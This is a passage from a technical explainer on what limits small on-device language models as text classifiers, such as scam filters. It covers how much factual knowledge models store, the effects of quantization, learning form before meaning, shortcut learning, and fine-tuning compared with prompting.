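All four rows are extrapolations. The largest model that Allen-Zhu and Li used for the 2-bit estimate had half a billion parameters, and the random-string estimate comes from models with 20 million or fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, the amount a model with 7 billion parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter.

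Real training text is less favourable to storing facts than the text in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about people who rarely appeared again. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful information as they did without the added text. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. A small model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far less than 750 MB of useful facts, and rare facts are the most likely to be missing.

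### Which labels need stored facts

Many labels require little factual knowledge. To decide whether a message is about a parcel, or whether the writer says she gave away a code, a model needs a good command of the language and a few facts that are common in its training text. For example, even a small model has probably seen many warnings that banks don't ask for codes.

Other labels depend on rare facts. For example, a model may need to know a small building society's real web address to judge a link in a message, or know that a new slang word refers to a drug.

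*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) measures how knowledge of such facts grows with model size. (Bojie Li is not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The test has seven levels of questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Many questions ask for the year an institution was founded, which a model can't work out from anything else. Across 93 freely downloadable models with at least 135 million parameters, the score rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

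Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Over 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Li calculates that the gain would have been about 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning scores. Waiting for the next generation of small models may therefore help with reasoning but not with rare facts.

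The effect of size is probably somewhat inflated. Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, about 15 percent of the total, reasoning that such questions tend to be ambiguous. This filter favours larger models but has less effect on the comparison between older and newer models of equal size.

Parameters that a model doesn't use for every token can still store facts. Some models divide their layers into "experts" and use only a few of them at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used just 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of a model without experts. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual scores better than the number in use. If Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced behaves the same way, it could store far more facts than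 a 3-billion-parameter model, even though it uses only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

An app can also keep the facts outside the model. A list of 10,000 banks' web addresses at 30 characters each takes 300 kB, and ordinary software can search it without error. No model of any size contains facts from after its training ended, so a filter for new scams needs an outside source.

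### Steps before the label

A decoder that answers with a single word has to compute its answer in one pass through its layers, of which Gemma 4 E2B has 35. Each layer can do many things in parallel, but a conclusion that depends on another has to be computed in a later layer. In the bank scam, the model has to identify Friday's speaker as Monday's caller and detect that nobody has confirmed the caller's claim to be from the bank before it can assess the request for a code.

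Unlike an encoder with a classification layer, a decoder can add processing steps by writing out its reasoning before the label, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass. Google measured about 50 tokens a second for E2B on a recent Samsung phone. At that speed, 200 tokens of reasoning add about 4 seconds.

Extra steps don't replace missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode in which they reason before answering. Reasoning raised the factual score by 2.3 points on average, but the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. It may help a model retrieve a stored fact, but it can't recover one the model never stored. Two models can also hold equally many facts but differ in how many steps they allow. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models with two or more layers stored about the same amount per parameter regardless of depth.

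We know much less about how many layers a given classification task needs than about how many facts a model can store. In the experiment where Qwen3-4B marked the scope of negations, copying out the scope worked best, and spreading the work over many tokens may have helped. The extra steps can't fully explain the result, though, because writing a row of zeros and ones also spreads the work over many tokens, and it never worked.

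Phone makers also have a reason to avoid deep models. Lu and colleagues found that wide models with fewer layers process a prompt faster because the hardware can run more of the computation in parallel.

### Definitions and examples in the prompt

A developer can put a missing fact in the prompt, along with category definitions and a few labelled examples, but these help only if the model uses them. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of examples, and the results contrast with small models' strong general scores. Between March 2023 and September 2024, small models improved by an average of 12.5 percent on tests of common sense and problem solving, while Meta's Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved by 7.5 percent. The best small model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, came close to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers warn that Phi's lead may be partly due to overfitting, and they left out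 mathematics, where small models lag well behind.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 2.1 percent on average. Gemma 2 gained the most, at 4.8 percent, while LaMini lost more than 2 percent. Larger models generally gained more than smaller ones. The examples clearly helped on difficult science questions but barely helped on two easier tests, one about how a story continues and one about everyday physics.

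These results may understate how much examples can help a classifier. In a science quiz, an example mainly shows the format of the answer. But if a shop calls a message "urgent" only when a delivery is due the same day, examples give the model information it could not have learned in training. The models are also old (the newest dates from September 2024), and most were not trained to follow instructions.

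The study didn't cover written definitions, which most developers would try first. Models may not follow a definition that departs from common usage, because they would have to give up their usual answer. In the negation experiments, they often repeated that answer when a "not" should have changed it.

Adding examples to the prompt also slows the model down on a phone. Five examples of 60 tokens each would double the length of a 300-token prompt and roughly double the time the model needs to read it. A developer with several hundred labelled messages can avoid this delay by training the model on them instead. Lu and colleagues suggest combining training with examples in the prompt.

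### What quantization removes

Rounding a model's parameters saves memory, but it can harm classification in ways that are hard to notice in the model's writing. Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, trained language models to run a smart home on an ordinary processor. For each request, the model had to pick the right device and action, write them in a fixed format, and reply in a sentence. At 16 and 8 bits, the models remained highly accurate at identifying what the user wanted. At 4 bits, the replies were still fluent, but the models chose the wrong device or action noticeably more often. Accuracy was about 80 to 86 percent on messier requests written by people and on kinds of requests outside the training data.

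A plausible explanation is that writing can stay fluent despite small errors. "I've turned on the lamp" and "The lamp is on now" are both good replies, so it hardly matters if rounding changes which one the model produces. But when the model has to choose a device, only one is correct. If the scores for "lamp" and "heater" are 2.1 and 2.0, a rounding error of 0.2 can reverse their ranking, and the model will write a fluent reply describing the wrong action. A developer who checks a compressed model by chatting with it could miss this.

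Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern for stored facts. Rounding weights to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. In a fixed 3 GB of memory, a phone can hold 3 billion parameters at 8 bits or 6 billion at 4 bits. By these figures, the smaller model would store 6 billion bits of facts and the larger one only 4.2 billion.

However, Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training. Google and Apple now simulate that rounding as they train. This could well reduce the loss, but newer tests of how quantization affects a classifier's labels seem scarce.

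A classifier also gains less speed from 4-bit parameters than a chatbot does, because it spends most of its time processing input rather than generating text. When Lu and colleagues compared formats for one small model, the best 4-bit format cut the time per generated token by half on average, but cut the time to process a 50-token prompt by only 13 percent. For a classifier, the main benefit of 4-bit parameters is that they use less memory.

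### Whether choosing a label needs less capacity than writing

These limits may matter little for classification. A choice between two labels contains one bit of information and a choice among twelve contains 3.6, whereas a written answer contains hundreds. The classification layer for two labels in Qwen3.5-4B has only about 5,000 weights, and the Korean classifier with 0.56 million parameters can sort some texts about as well as a far larger model.

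But a short answer can still take a lot of work to find. "Does this message contain the word 'password'?" and "Is this message trying to deceive me?" both have one-bit answers. A few lines of ordinary code can answer the first, while the second may require rare facts and several linked inferences. The smart-home experiment is also evidence against the objection, since label choice got worse at 4 bits while the writing stayed fluent.

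*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares detecting something with describing it. EMBGuard, a safety filter for robots, receives an image and a proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, names the type of risk and describes the hazard. Watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is not, nor is watering the plant when there is no power strip. These cases work like contrast pairs, because the label depends on how the action and the scene combine.

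The researchers trained two versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of images and actions. They tested both versions on 329 real photographs and 563 computer-generated images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Photographs, 2B | Photographs, 4B | Generated images, 2B | Generated images, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a risk | 51.6 | 54.3 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| Naming the type of risk | 44.6 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
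| Describing the hazard | 7.4 | 14.6 | 36.6 | 50.1 |

Doubling the model's size improved detection by less than 3 points, but it raised the accuracy of descriptions by 13.5 points on the generated images and nearly doubled it on the photographs. The larger version came close to GPT-5.1, a commercial model from 2025, in detecting risks (71.2 against 69.1 percent on the generated images), but GPT-5.1 was still better at describing hazards, with 57.0 percent.

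The photographs are weak evidence that detection needs little capacity. About half of the scenes are harmless, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and neither version did much better. People scored 85.6 percent on a sample of the same test. The generated images are more informative, but the two versions' detection scores on them differ by only about the margin of error. Each version's description score covers only the risky scenes it had flagged, so the two versions were not describing exactly the same scenes.

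Model size can matter for detection too. Without Choi and colleagues' training, Qwen3-VL detected risks in the generated images with 59.4 percent accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 58.3 at 4 billion, 67.7 at 8 billion and 71.8 at 32 billion. Training raised the 2-billion version to 68.3 percent, about the level of the untrained 8-billion version. It helped much less with explaining the risks at 4 billion parameters, where the score for descriptions rose from 48.6 to 50.1 percent.

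Whether a label alone is enough depends on what the app does with it. Choi and colleagues passed the filters' output to larger models that had to choose a safe action. The models' choices matched people's recommendations 90.4 percent of the time when both the risk type and the hazard were right, 58.6 percent when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4 percent when both were wrong. An app that only moves scams to another folder doesn't need a description, but if an app tells the user why a message is dangerous, a wrong reason could lead her to check the wrong thing.

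### When a larger model would help

A model's size most clearly limits how many rare facts it can store and, in the robot experiment, how well it explains its decisions. Size also appears to affect how well a model learns what rare constructions mean. It doesn't set a fixed limit on how accurately a model can sort text into a few categories, and some small harm filters match much larger ones on the task they were trained for. Models with more parameters usually have more layers and use the prompt better, but a developer can often add layers and improve prompt use without making the model larger.

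Before choosing a larger model, a developer can take the messages that the small one gets wrong and change one thing at a time.

| Change | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Add the relevant fact to the prompt | The model had not stored the fact, or could not retrieve it |
| Let the model write out its reasoning before the label | One pass through the layers was not enough |
| Train the model on labelled examples | It made poor use of the definitions and examples in its prompt |
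| Run the same model at 8 or 16 bits | Quantization had changed the label |

These tests can overlap, since training may also teach the model a missing fact or a surface cue. The developer should check any improvement on new messages, including contrast pairs. If a 4-billion-parameter model still calls the real bank's Friday message a scam after all four changes, it is reasonable to try a larger one.

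## Why form is learned before meaning

A small model can write faultless English and still give the real bank's conversation and the scammer's the same label. Good grammar with a weaker grasp of meaning is common in small language models, and there is a short argument for expecting it:

- Grammatical patterns are frequent and mostly local. Almost any page of text shows that "the message" goes with "was" and "the messages" with "were", and the words that have to agree are usually close together.
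- Meaning depends on rarer facts and on combining them. To recognise the bank scam, a model has to connect what a caller claimed on Monday with what he asks for on Friday.
- Training rewards the cheapest cue that predicts the answer, which is the one that takes the least computation. Once that cue gives the right answer most of the time, few errors remain for training to correct.

If so, a model should learn form before meaning, and a small model may never learn meaning. Good evidence supports this order, but the premises are only partly true, and some small models do learn meaning.

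### Separate tests for grammar and meaning

Many researchers use the distinction between formal and functional competence from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence is understanding and using language in the world. Mahowald and colleagues judged large models surprisingly good at the first and patchy at the second. The distinction is close to the one between form and meaning, but not the same. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts the meanings of individual words as formal competence and general knowledge of concepts as functional. Knowing what "locked" means would be formal, while knowing what a locked account prevents a customer from doing would be functional.

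The usual test of grammar is BLiMP. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes it as 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "The messages were late" and "The messages was late". The model gets a point if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

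EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a model has to match two contexts to two targets. The contexts might be "The parcel is still in the van" and "The parcel is on the doorstep", and the targets "The driver has it" and "The driver has left it". The items work like contrast pairs, so a general preference for one target doesn't help. Guessing scores 50 percent if each match counts separately and 25 percent if both must be right. Published scores use both methods, so they are not always comparable.

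### How little text grammar takes

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight Pythia models through training. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points in training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. Scores on BLiMP and another grammar test levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of the 300 billion in the full training. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. The three smallest models, with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters, did no better than guessing on many of the six.

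Other work finds a similar order. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed text between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, without a matching jump in its knowledge and reasoning scores. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo 3 models learned word forms and sentence structure before their vectors for word meanings stabilized.

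Models that see very little text show the gap most clearly. The BabyLM project limits training to about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. The models in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) mostly scored around 70 percent on BLiMP and 50 to 51 percent on EWoK, where guessing scores 50. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tried harder to teach world knowledge to a French model with 125 million parameters. It added Wikipedia articles chosen for the test, then dictionary definitions, then relevant text in the prompt. With or without these additions, the model scored between 49.9 and 51.0 percent on EWoK, well within the range expected from guessing. The result doesn't show whether the model's small size or its limited training text was responsible.

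The gap can appear even in words as common as "a" and "the". *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes placing these words grammatically from using them appropriately in conversation, such as saying "the parcel" only when the listener knows which parcel. Models trained on about as much language as a child encounters did not match what English-speaking children know by two or three, and models that did well on one skill did not necessarily do well on the other.

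Grammar's early lead may come partly from the tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models scored above chance on the grammar tests before any training, so some items must be easy for reasons unrelated to grammar. The French study shows how this can happen. Its model scored 34 percent, well below chance, on a translated supplement to BLiMP. The correct sentences systematically contained rarer words, and the model chose sentences with more common words whether or not they were grammatical. The same preference would raise the score on any test where the correct sentences had the more common words.

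The gap is also hard to measure, because a percentage point on a grammar test isn't equivalent to one on a reasoning test. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-1.4b scored 82.4 percent on BLiMP and 75.7 percent on a mix of tasks covering everyday physics, keeping track of situations and spotting absurd statements. A difference of under 7 points doesn't suggest that the model has learned form without meaning.

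### What "let alone" means to a model

A better comparison tests the form and meaning of the same phrase. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* does this for "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", using 36 models with 68 million to 13 billion parameters.

The meaning test starts with a sentence such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." This implies that the huge rock is further along some scale of difficulty, so lifting the tiny one should be easier. The researchers measured how probable each model found two possible continuations:

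- "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one."
- "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one."

A model could choose "easier" just from having learned that huge rocks are heavy. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which doesn't imply that one rock is easier to lift than the other. The model gets a point only if its preference for "easier" is stronger after "let alone" than after "or".

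They calculated this using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is higher for less expected text. For each opening sentence, the preference is:

D = surprisal of the "harder" sentence − surprisal of the "easier" sentence

Accuracy is the share of examples where D is greater after "let alone" than after "or". If a model assigns the "easier" sentence four times the probability of the "harder" one after "let alone", D is log₂ 4, or 2. If the "easier" sentence is only twice as probable after "or", D is log₂ 2, or 1, and the example counts as correct. If it were eight times as probable after "or", the example would count as incorrect, even though the model assigned the true statement the higher probability both times. Guessing scores 50 percent. The dataset has about 3,500 sentence pairs for each phrase and balances the order of the items and the use of words such as "easier"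 and "harder", so a general preference for the more common word doesn't raise accuracy.

The form test uses sentences that work with "and" but not with "let alone". For example, "I could lift a tiny rock and a huge one" is fine, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd because "let alone" normally needs a negative before it. The model gets a point if a change such as removing the negative lowers the probability of the "let alone" sentence more than it lowers that of the version with an ordinary conjunction.

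The table shows average scores over the four phrases for ten of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder | 150 million | 94.8% | 78.0% |
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 375 million | 86.9% | 84.8% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Ettin decoder | 400 million | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 99.4% | 52.0% |
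| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Every model scored on form got more than 80 percent, except BERT-large. On meaning, the researchers found that models below roughly 400 million parameters were generally at or below chance, and they name the 150-million-parameter Ettin encoder as the exception. The boundary is not sharp, since ModernBERT-Large is slightly below it and did well, while Pythia-1.4b is far above it and barely beat chance. Some small models, including Pythia-160m, scored so far below 50 percent that chance is an unlikely explanation. For these models, "let alone" tended to shift the probabilities in the wrong direction.

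When the researchers analysed parameter count, amount of training text and type of model together, only parameter count had a significant effect. The amount of text may still matter, because it had a significant effect when analysed alone, and the two decoders with about 400 million parameters differ by 32 points. The Ettin decoder was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia-410m on about 260 billion. But they also differ in design and in the kinds of text they were trained on, so this pair alone can't show that the amount of text caused the gap.

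The researchers point out that the form and meaning tests require different kinds of ability. A model can learn that "let alone" needs a negative just from the words that usually precede it. The meaning test requires it to place two things on a scale and apply the result to another sentence. A harder form test or an easier meaning test would narrow the gap. An earlier study, *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), found that models trained on child-sized amounts of text learned the form but not the meaning. It used sentences about an orange crate and a green crate, which don't suggest any scale. The newer study used more natural sentences and found that models much smaller than earlier work had suggested had learned the meaning, although models trained on child-sized amounts of text still failed. A future test could find that even smaller models learn it.

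### The order of learning in Pythia-12b

The same researchers tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12b, which had the best final score on meaning. Its scores on form peaked early in training. Its BLiMP score also levelled off early, well before its score on the meaning of the four phrases rose above chance. Its scores on EWoK and on meaning improved gradually.

The researchers also found that changes in the meaning score from one checkpoint to the next had almost no correlation with changes in the form or BLiMP scores. They had a moderate correlation (0.48) with changes in the score on the part of EWoK about physical relations. This fits the idea that understanding "let alone" draws on knowledge about the world, though a correlation can't show that one caused the other.

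To test whether the models were only repeating ordinary knowledge, the researchers reversed the sentences. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Pythia-12b shifted its probabilities towards that absurd meaning, as the phrase requires. The smaller Ettin models, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, learned to do this much later than they learned the sensible sentences. Early in training, they handled "let alone" correctly mainly where ordinary knowledge already favoured the right answer.

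These experiments don't strongly support the argument's second premise, that the obstacle is rare facts. Neither the fact that huge rocks are heavier than tiny ones nor the phrase "let alone" is rare. The phrase occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, or roughly 750,000 times in 260 billion tokens. Even with that much exposure, Pythia-410m scored 52 percent on the phrase's meaning. Pythia-12b learned the familiar properties of things, which the COMPS test covers, early, along with grammar. The ability to combine a phrase with a scale and draw a conclusion came late. Rare facts matter for other labels, since a small model has limited room to store them, but they are not the main obstacle here.

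The form and meaning of "let alone" appear in the same sentences, so the frequency of the phrase can't explain why models learn the form first. A more likely reason is that the grammar helps predict the next words almost every time, while the scale the phrase implies helps only when later text depends on it. Nobody has tested this directly for these phrases.

### How training rewards shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model comes to rely on surface cues because they usually give the right answer in its training examples. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known demonstration, HANS, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

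McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used three rules of thumb, all of which ignore part of the sentence's structure.

| Rule of thumb | Example where it fails | Training examples that fit the rule | Training examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence follows if all its words are in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
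| It follows if it appears as an unbroken string in the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| It follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts come from MNLI, a standard training set with about 393,000 examples, and each row includes the counts in the rows below it. The word-overlap rule is right in 89 percent of the cases it covers, and the 261 exceptions make up less than 0.1 percent of the set. A model that got every exception wrong would therefore have almost the same training accuracy. About half of the exceptions contain a negation, so a model could get those right by learning a second shortcut, that "not" signals a contradiction.

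All four models in the study, including BERT, scored well on MNLI's own test. On the HANS examples where the rules of thumb fail, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, while guessing would give 50 percent. BERT was wrong on every example that swapped two people's roles, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Ordinary people recruited online were about equally accurate whether the rules worked or failed, so the models' errors can't be explained by the examples being too difficult.

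BERT probably had the capacity to do better. Other tests had shown that it could match subjects with their verbs, which requires some ability to tell who is doing what. When McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8 percent with 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. The training examples therefore made the difference, though the model's design also had some influence. A model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did better on some of the HANS examples than two models that didn't.

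Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way reduces errors, without favoring easily learned cues over better ones. An easily learned cue removes most of the errors early. Whether the model then learns anything further depends on how many errors are left.

HANS tests word overlap. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a cue that is harder to notice, the sentence template, which is a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions about countries in the training text share a template, a model may associate that template with countries. A model in the study answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template as "Where is Paris located?"

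To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 factual statements. Each type of fact had its own template. Facts about countries used wording like "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and facts about genres used a different phrase with much the same meaning. The researchers then changed either the words or the template. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original fact, for models also trained to follow instructions.

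| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same template, words replaced by synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Same template, words replaced by opposites | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same meaning in a new sentence structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Wording from another type of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Larger models handled ordinary rewording better, but replacing words with their opposites hardly changed any model's answers, so all of them failed the contrast test. Wording borrowed from another type of fact cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, even though it expressed the same neutral relationship. The template alone didn't keep accuracy high, since filling it with random words reduced accuracy to between 13 and 24 percent. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore an extreme example. The experiment also tied each type of fact to a single template, a much stricter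 link than in ordinary text. It shows that models with 1 to 13 billion parameters can learn the shortcut, but not how often they do.

### Shortcuts in larger models

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on two classification tasks, including labeling tweets as positive or negative. When the instructions used synonyms, switching from familiar to unfamiliar templates lowered accuracy on the tweets from 85 to 48 percent for OLMo 2 7B and from 69 to 36 percent for GPT-4o. They also found related effects in whether models refused requests.

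These figures are less convincing than those from the controlled experiment. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the templates. They also counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had already answered that item correctly with it. This separates the model's successes from its failures before the comparison begins, so some drop would appear on the other templates even if the model had learned no link between templates and subjects.

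Making a model larger can even strengthen its response to a cue. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character either sees the move or misses it, and the model has to complete a sentence about where that character will look. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move but worse when the character had seen it.

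The word "thinks" explains much of this. People often say "Alex thinks the book is in the drawer" when they suspect that Alex is wrong, and otherwise say "knows". When the test sentence contained "thinks", the models favored the answer in which the character was mistaken, which helped in one kind of story and hurt in the other. Training to follow instructions reduced this effect, while further training for reasoning increased it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack any understanding of beliefs, and people respond to "thinks" in a similar way, though less strongly. But a larger model can learn an association between a word and an answer more thoroughly than a smaller one, even when the association is misleading.

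### When models lose track of the grammar

The idea that form comes first also holds less well when the form is difficult. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Madhusudan, Chen and Emami tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause. "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" has two, and the hardest sentences have six, with seven nouns before the first verb.

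Half of the 360 sentences describe plausible events, and the other half have the same structure but swap the verbs, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A model that followed the grammar would do equally well on both halves. The models came close to this when sentences had one or two nested clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the average gap rose to more than 9 points with six clauses.

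The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was much larger on simple questions than on average. When asked what a particular person, animal or vehicle did, the models were right 78.8 percent of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2 percent for implausible ones. On questions about the consequences of an action, they did worse on plausible sentences (14.8 percent) than on implausible ones (20.4 percent), apparently because a familiar association led them to the wrong event. A trial with 24 volunteers found no consistent advantage for plausible sentences, but it used only eight sentences, with no more than four nested clauses.

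Written reasoning helped Claude recover the structure. On the easiest questions about the most deeply nested sentences, its accuracy rose from 80.9 to 94.6 percent for plausible sentences and from 43.0 to 91.9 percent for implausible ones. The other two models gained more on the plausible sentences, so written reasoning doesn't always reduce the reliance on association. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

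The models lost the grammar of these sentences but kept the sense of what dogs and doctors usually do. This does not contradict the claim that form is learned before meaning, because knowing that dogs chase cats is different from knowing what a sentence says about a particular dog. The association is also easier to use here than the grammar, since deeply nested clauses are rare and put a noun far from its verb. The premise that grammar is frequent and local holds for phrases like "the messages were" but not for these sentences.

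### What remains of the argument

Language models usually learn common, local grammar from far less text than they need to learn what a sentence implies. Many models below about 400 million parameters have shown a grasp of a phrase's grammar but not its meaning. A broader claim, which also fits the nested clauses, is that a model first learns whatever is frequent and easy to compute, which may be grammar, word overlap or a familiar association. It learns more only if its training contains enough cases where those cues fail and it has the capacity to use something else.

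This gives no reason to expect a phone's 2- or 4-billion-parameter model to be insensitive to meaning, although Pythia-1.4b shows that having more than 400 million parameters doesn't guarantee sensitivity to it. The risk is greater for the encoders with around 100 million parameters that developers often train as classifiers. Even for these encoders, the labelled examples may matter as much as size, since BERT's failures on HANS largely disappeared when its training set changed.

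The equivalent for a scam filter would be to add genuine bank notices and quoted warnings to a training set in which "your account is locked" almost always means a scam. These examples need to be chosen carefully. In a follow-up experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that imply the sentence they are paired with, but kept those that don't. BERT then misclassified every example of the omitted kind, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence never implies the other sentence. Similarly, if every training message that quotes a scam is harmless, the filter may learn that quotation marks make a message safe.

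## Sorting into fixed categories: topics, intents and translation errors

Many sorting tasks are easier than catching scams, because nobody has written the text to fool the classifier. For example, an insurer may want to identify which emails are reminders, or a shop may want to find messages that ask for a refund. The categories are fixed, and staff have often already labelled thousands of past messages. A model with 1 to 3 billion parameters can do these tasks well, sometimes better than a much larger model, but usually only after it has been trained for the task.

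### Prompting and training compared

A direct comparison of the two methods comes from Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models in the Real World*. (This is Lujun Li, not the Bojie Li who measured factual knowledge.) They tested two Llama 3.2 models and ModernBERT-base, an encoder with 149 million parameters, on three tasks:

- Sorting EU laws into regulations, decisions and directives, with 3,039 training texts.
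- Sorting academic papers into 11 subject areas, with 15,682 training texts.
- Deciding whether the latest email in a thread between an insurer and a client is a reminder, with 2,015 training texts. The threads mix English, French, German and Luxembourgish.

In some tests the models received only a prompt. In others, the researchers added a classification layer and, according to the paper, trained only that layer on the labelled texts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

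| Model and method | EU laws | Academic papers | Insurance emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 9 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompt | 33.0 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt | 34.6 | 31.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt with examples | 50.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 39.8 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompt | 83.3 | 68.2 | – |
| ModernBERT-base, trained | 33.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |
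| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 99.9 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 99.8 | 90.4 | 96.0 |

Li and colleagues describe the prompted small models as performing roughly at the level of guessing, which is true for the emails but not for the academic papers. On the emails, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy of 50.0 percent and macro-F1 of 0.333 are exactly what it would score by giving every email the same label. On the academic papers, it reached 47.1 percent with examples in the prompt, about five times the rate for guessing.

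The near-perfect scores on EU laws may mean little, because a law usually names its type in its title and the model may only have had to find that one word. If so, the 70-billion-parameter model's score of 39.8 percent looks more like a problem with the prompt or with how the software parsed the answers than a failure to understand the laws. ModernBERT apparently gave every law the same label even after training. The researchers think it had seen too little text of this kind, but they also used the same learning rate for all the models, which may not have suited ModernBERT.

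The emails are better evidence of sorting by meaning, because a client can chase a late payment politely without using the word "reminder". On these emails, the trained 3-billion-parameter model clearly beat the prompted 70-billion one. The researchers didn't send the emails to GPT-4o mini because they were worried about leaking data. The error rate fell from 13.5 percent with 1 billion parameters to 4.0 percent with 3 billion, although the researchers describe the benefit of increasing a small model's size as marginal. The emails included no contrast pairs, such as a real reminder and an email saying that no reminder is necessary, so the trained models may still have relied partly on cues.

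Putting examples in the prompt raised the 3-billion model's accuracy by about 16 points on both the laws and the papers. Lu and colleagues found a much smaller average gain, 2.1 percent, on general tests. The 1-billion model gained 6 points on the laws and lost 5 on the papers. Having the 3-billion model reason in writing before answering helped less than examples did. Reasoning helped an 8-billion model more, raising its accuracy on the papers from 55.4 to 65.0 percent.

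The researchers also varied the number of training texts, using 50, 150 and 1,500. A small number was enough for the laws, but accuracy on the papers and emails depended heavily on the number of training texts. Making the classification layer deeper hardly helped, as accuracy stayed between 89 and 92 percent with one to five layers.

### Errors in translations

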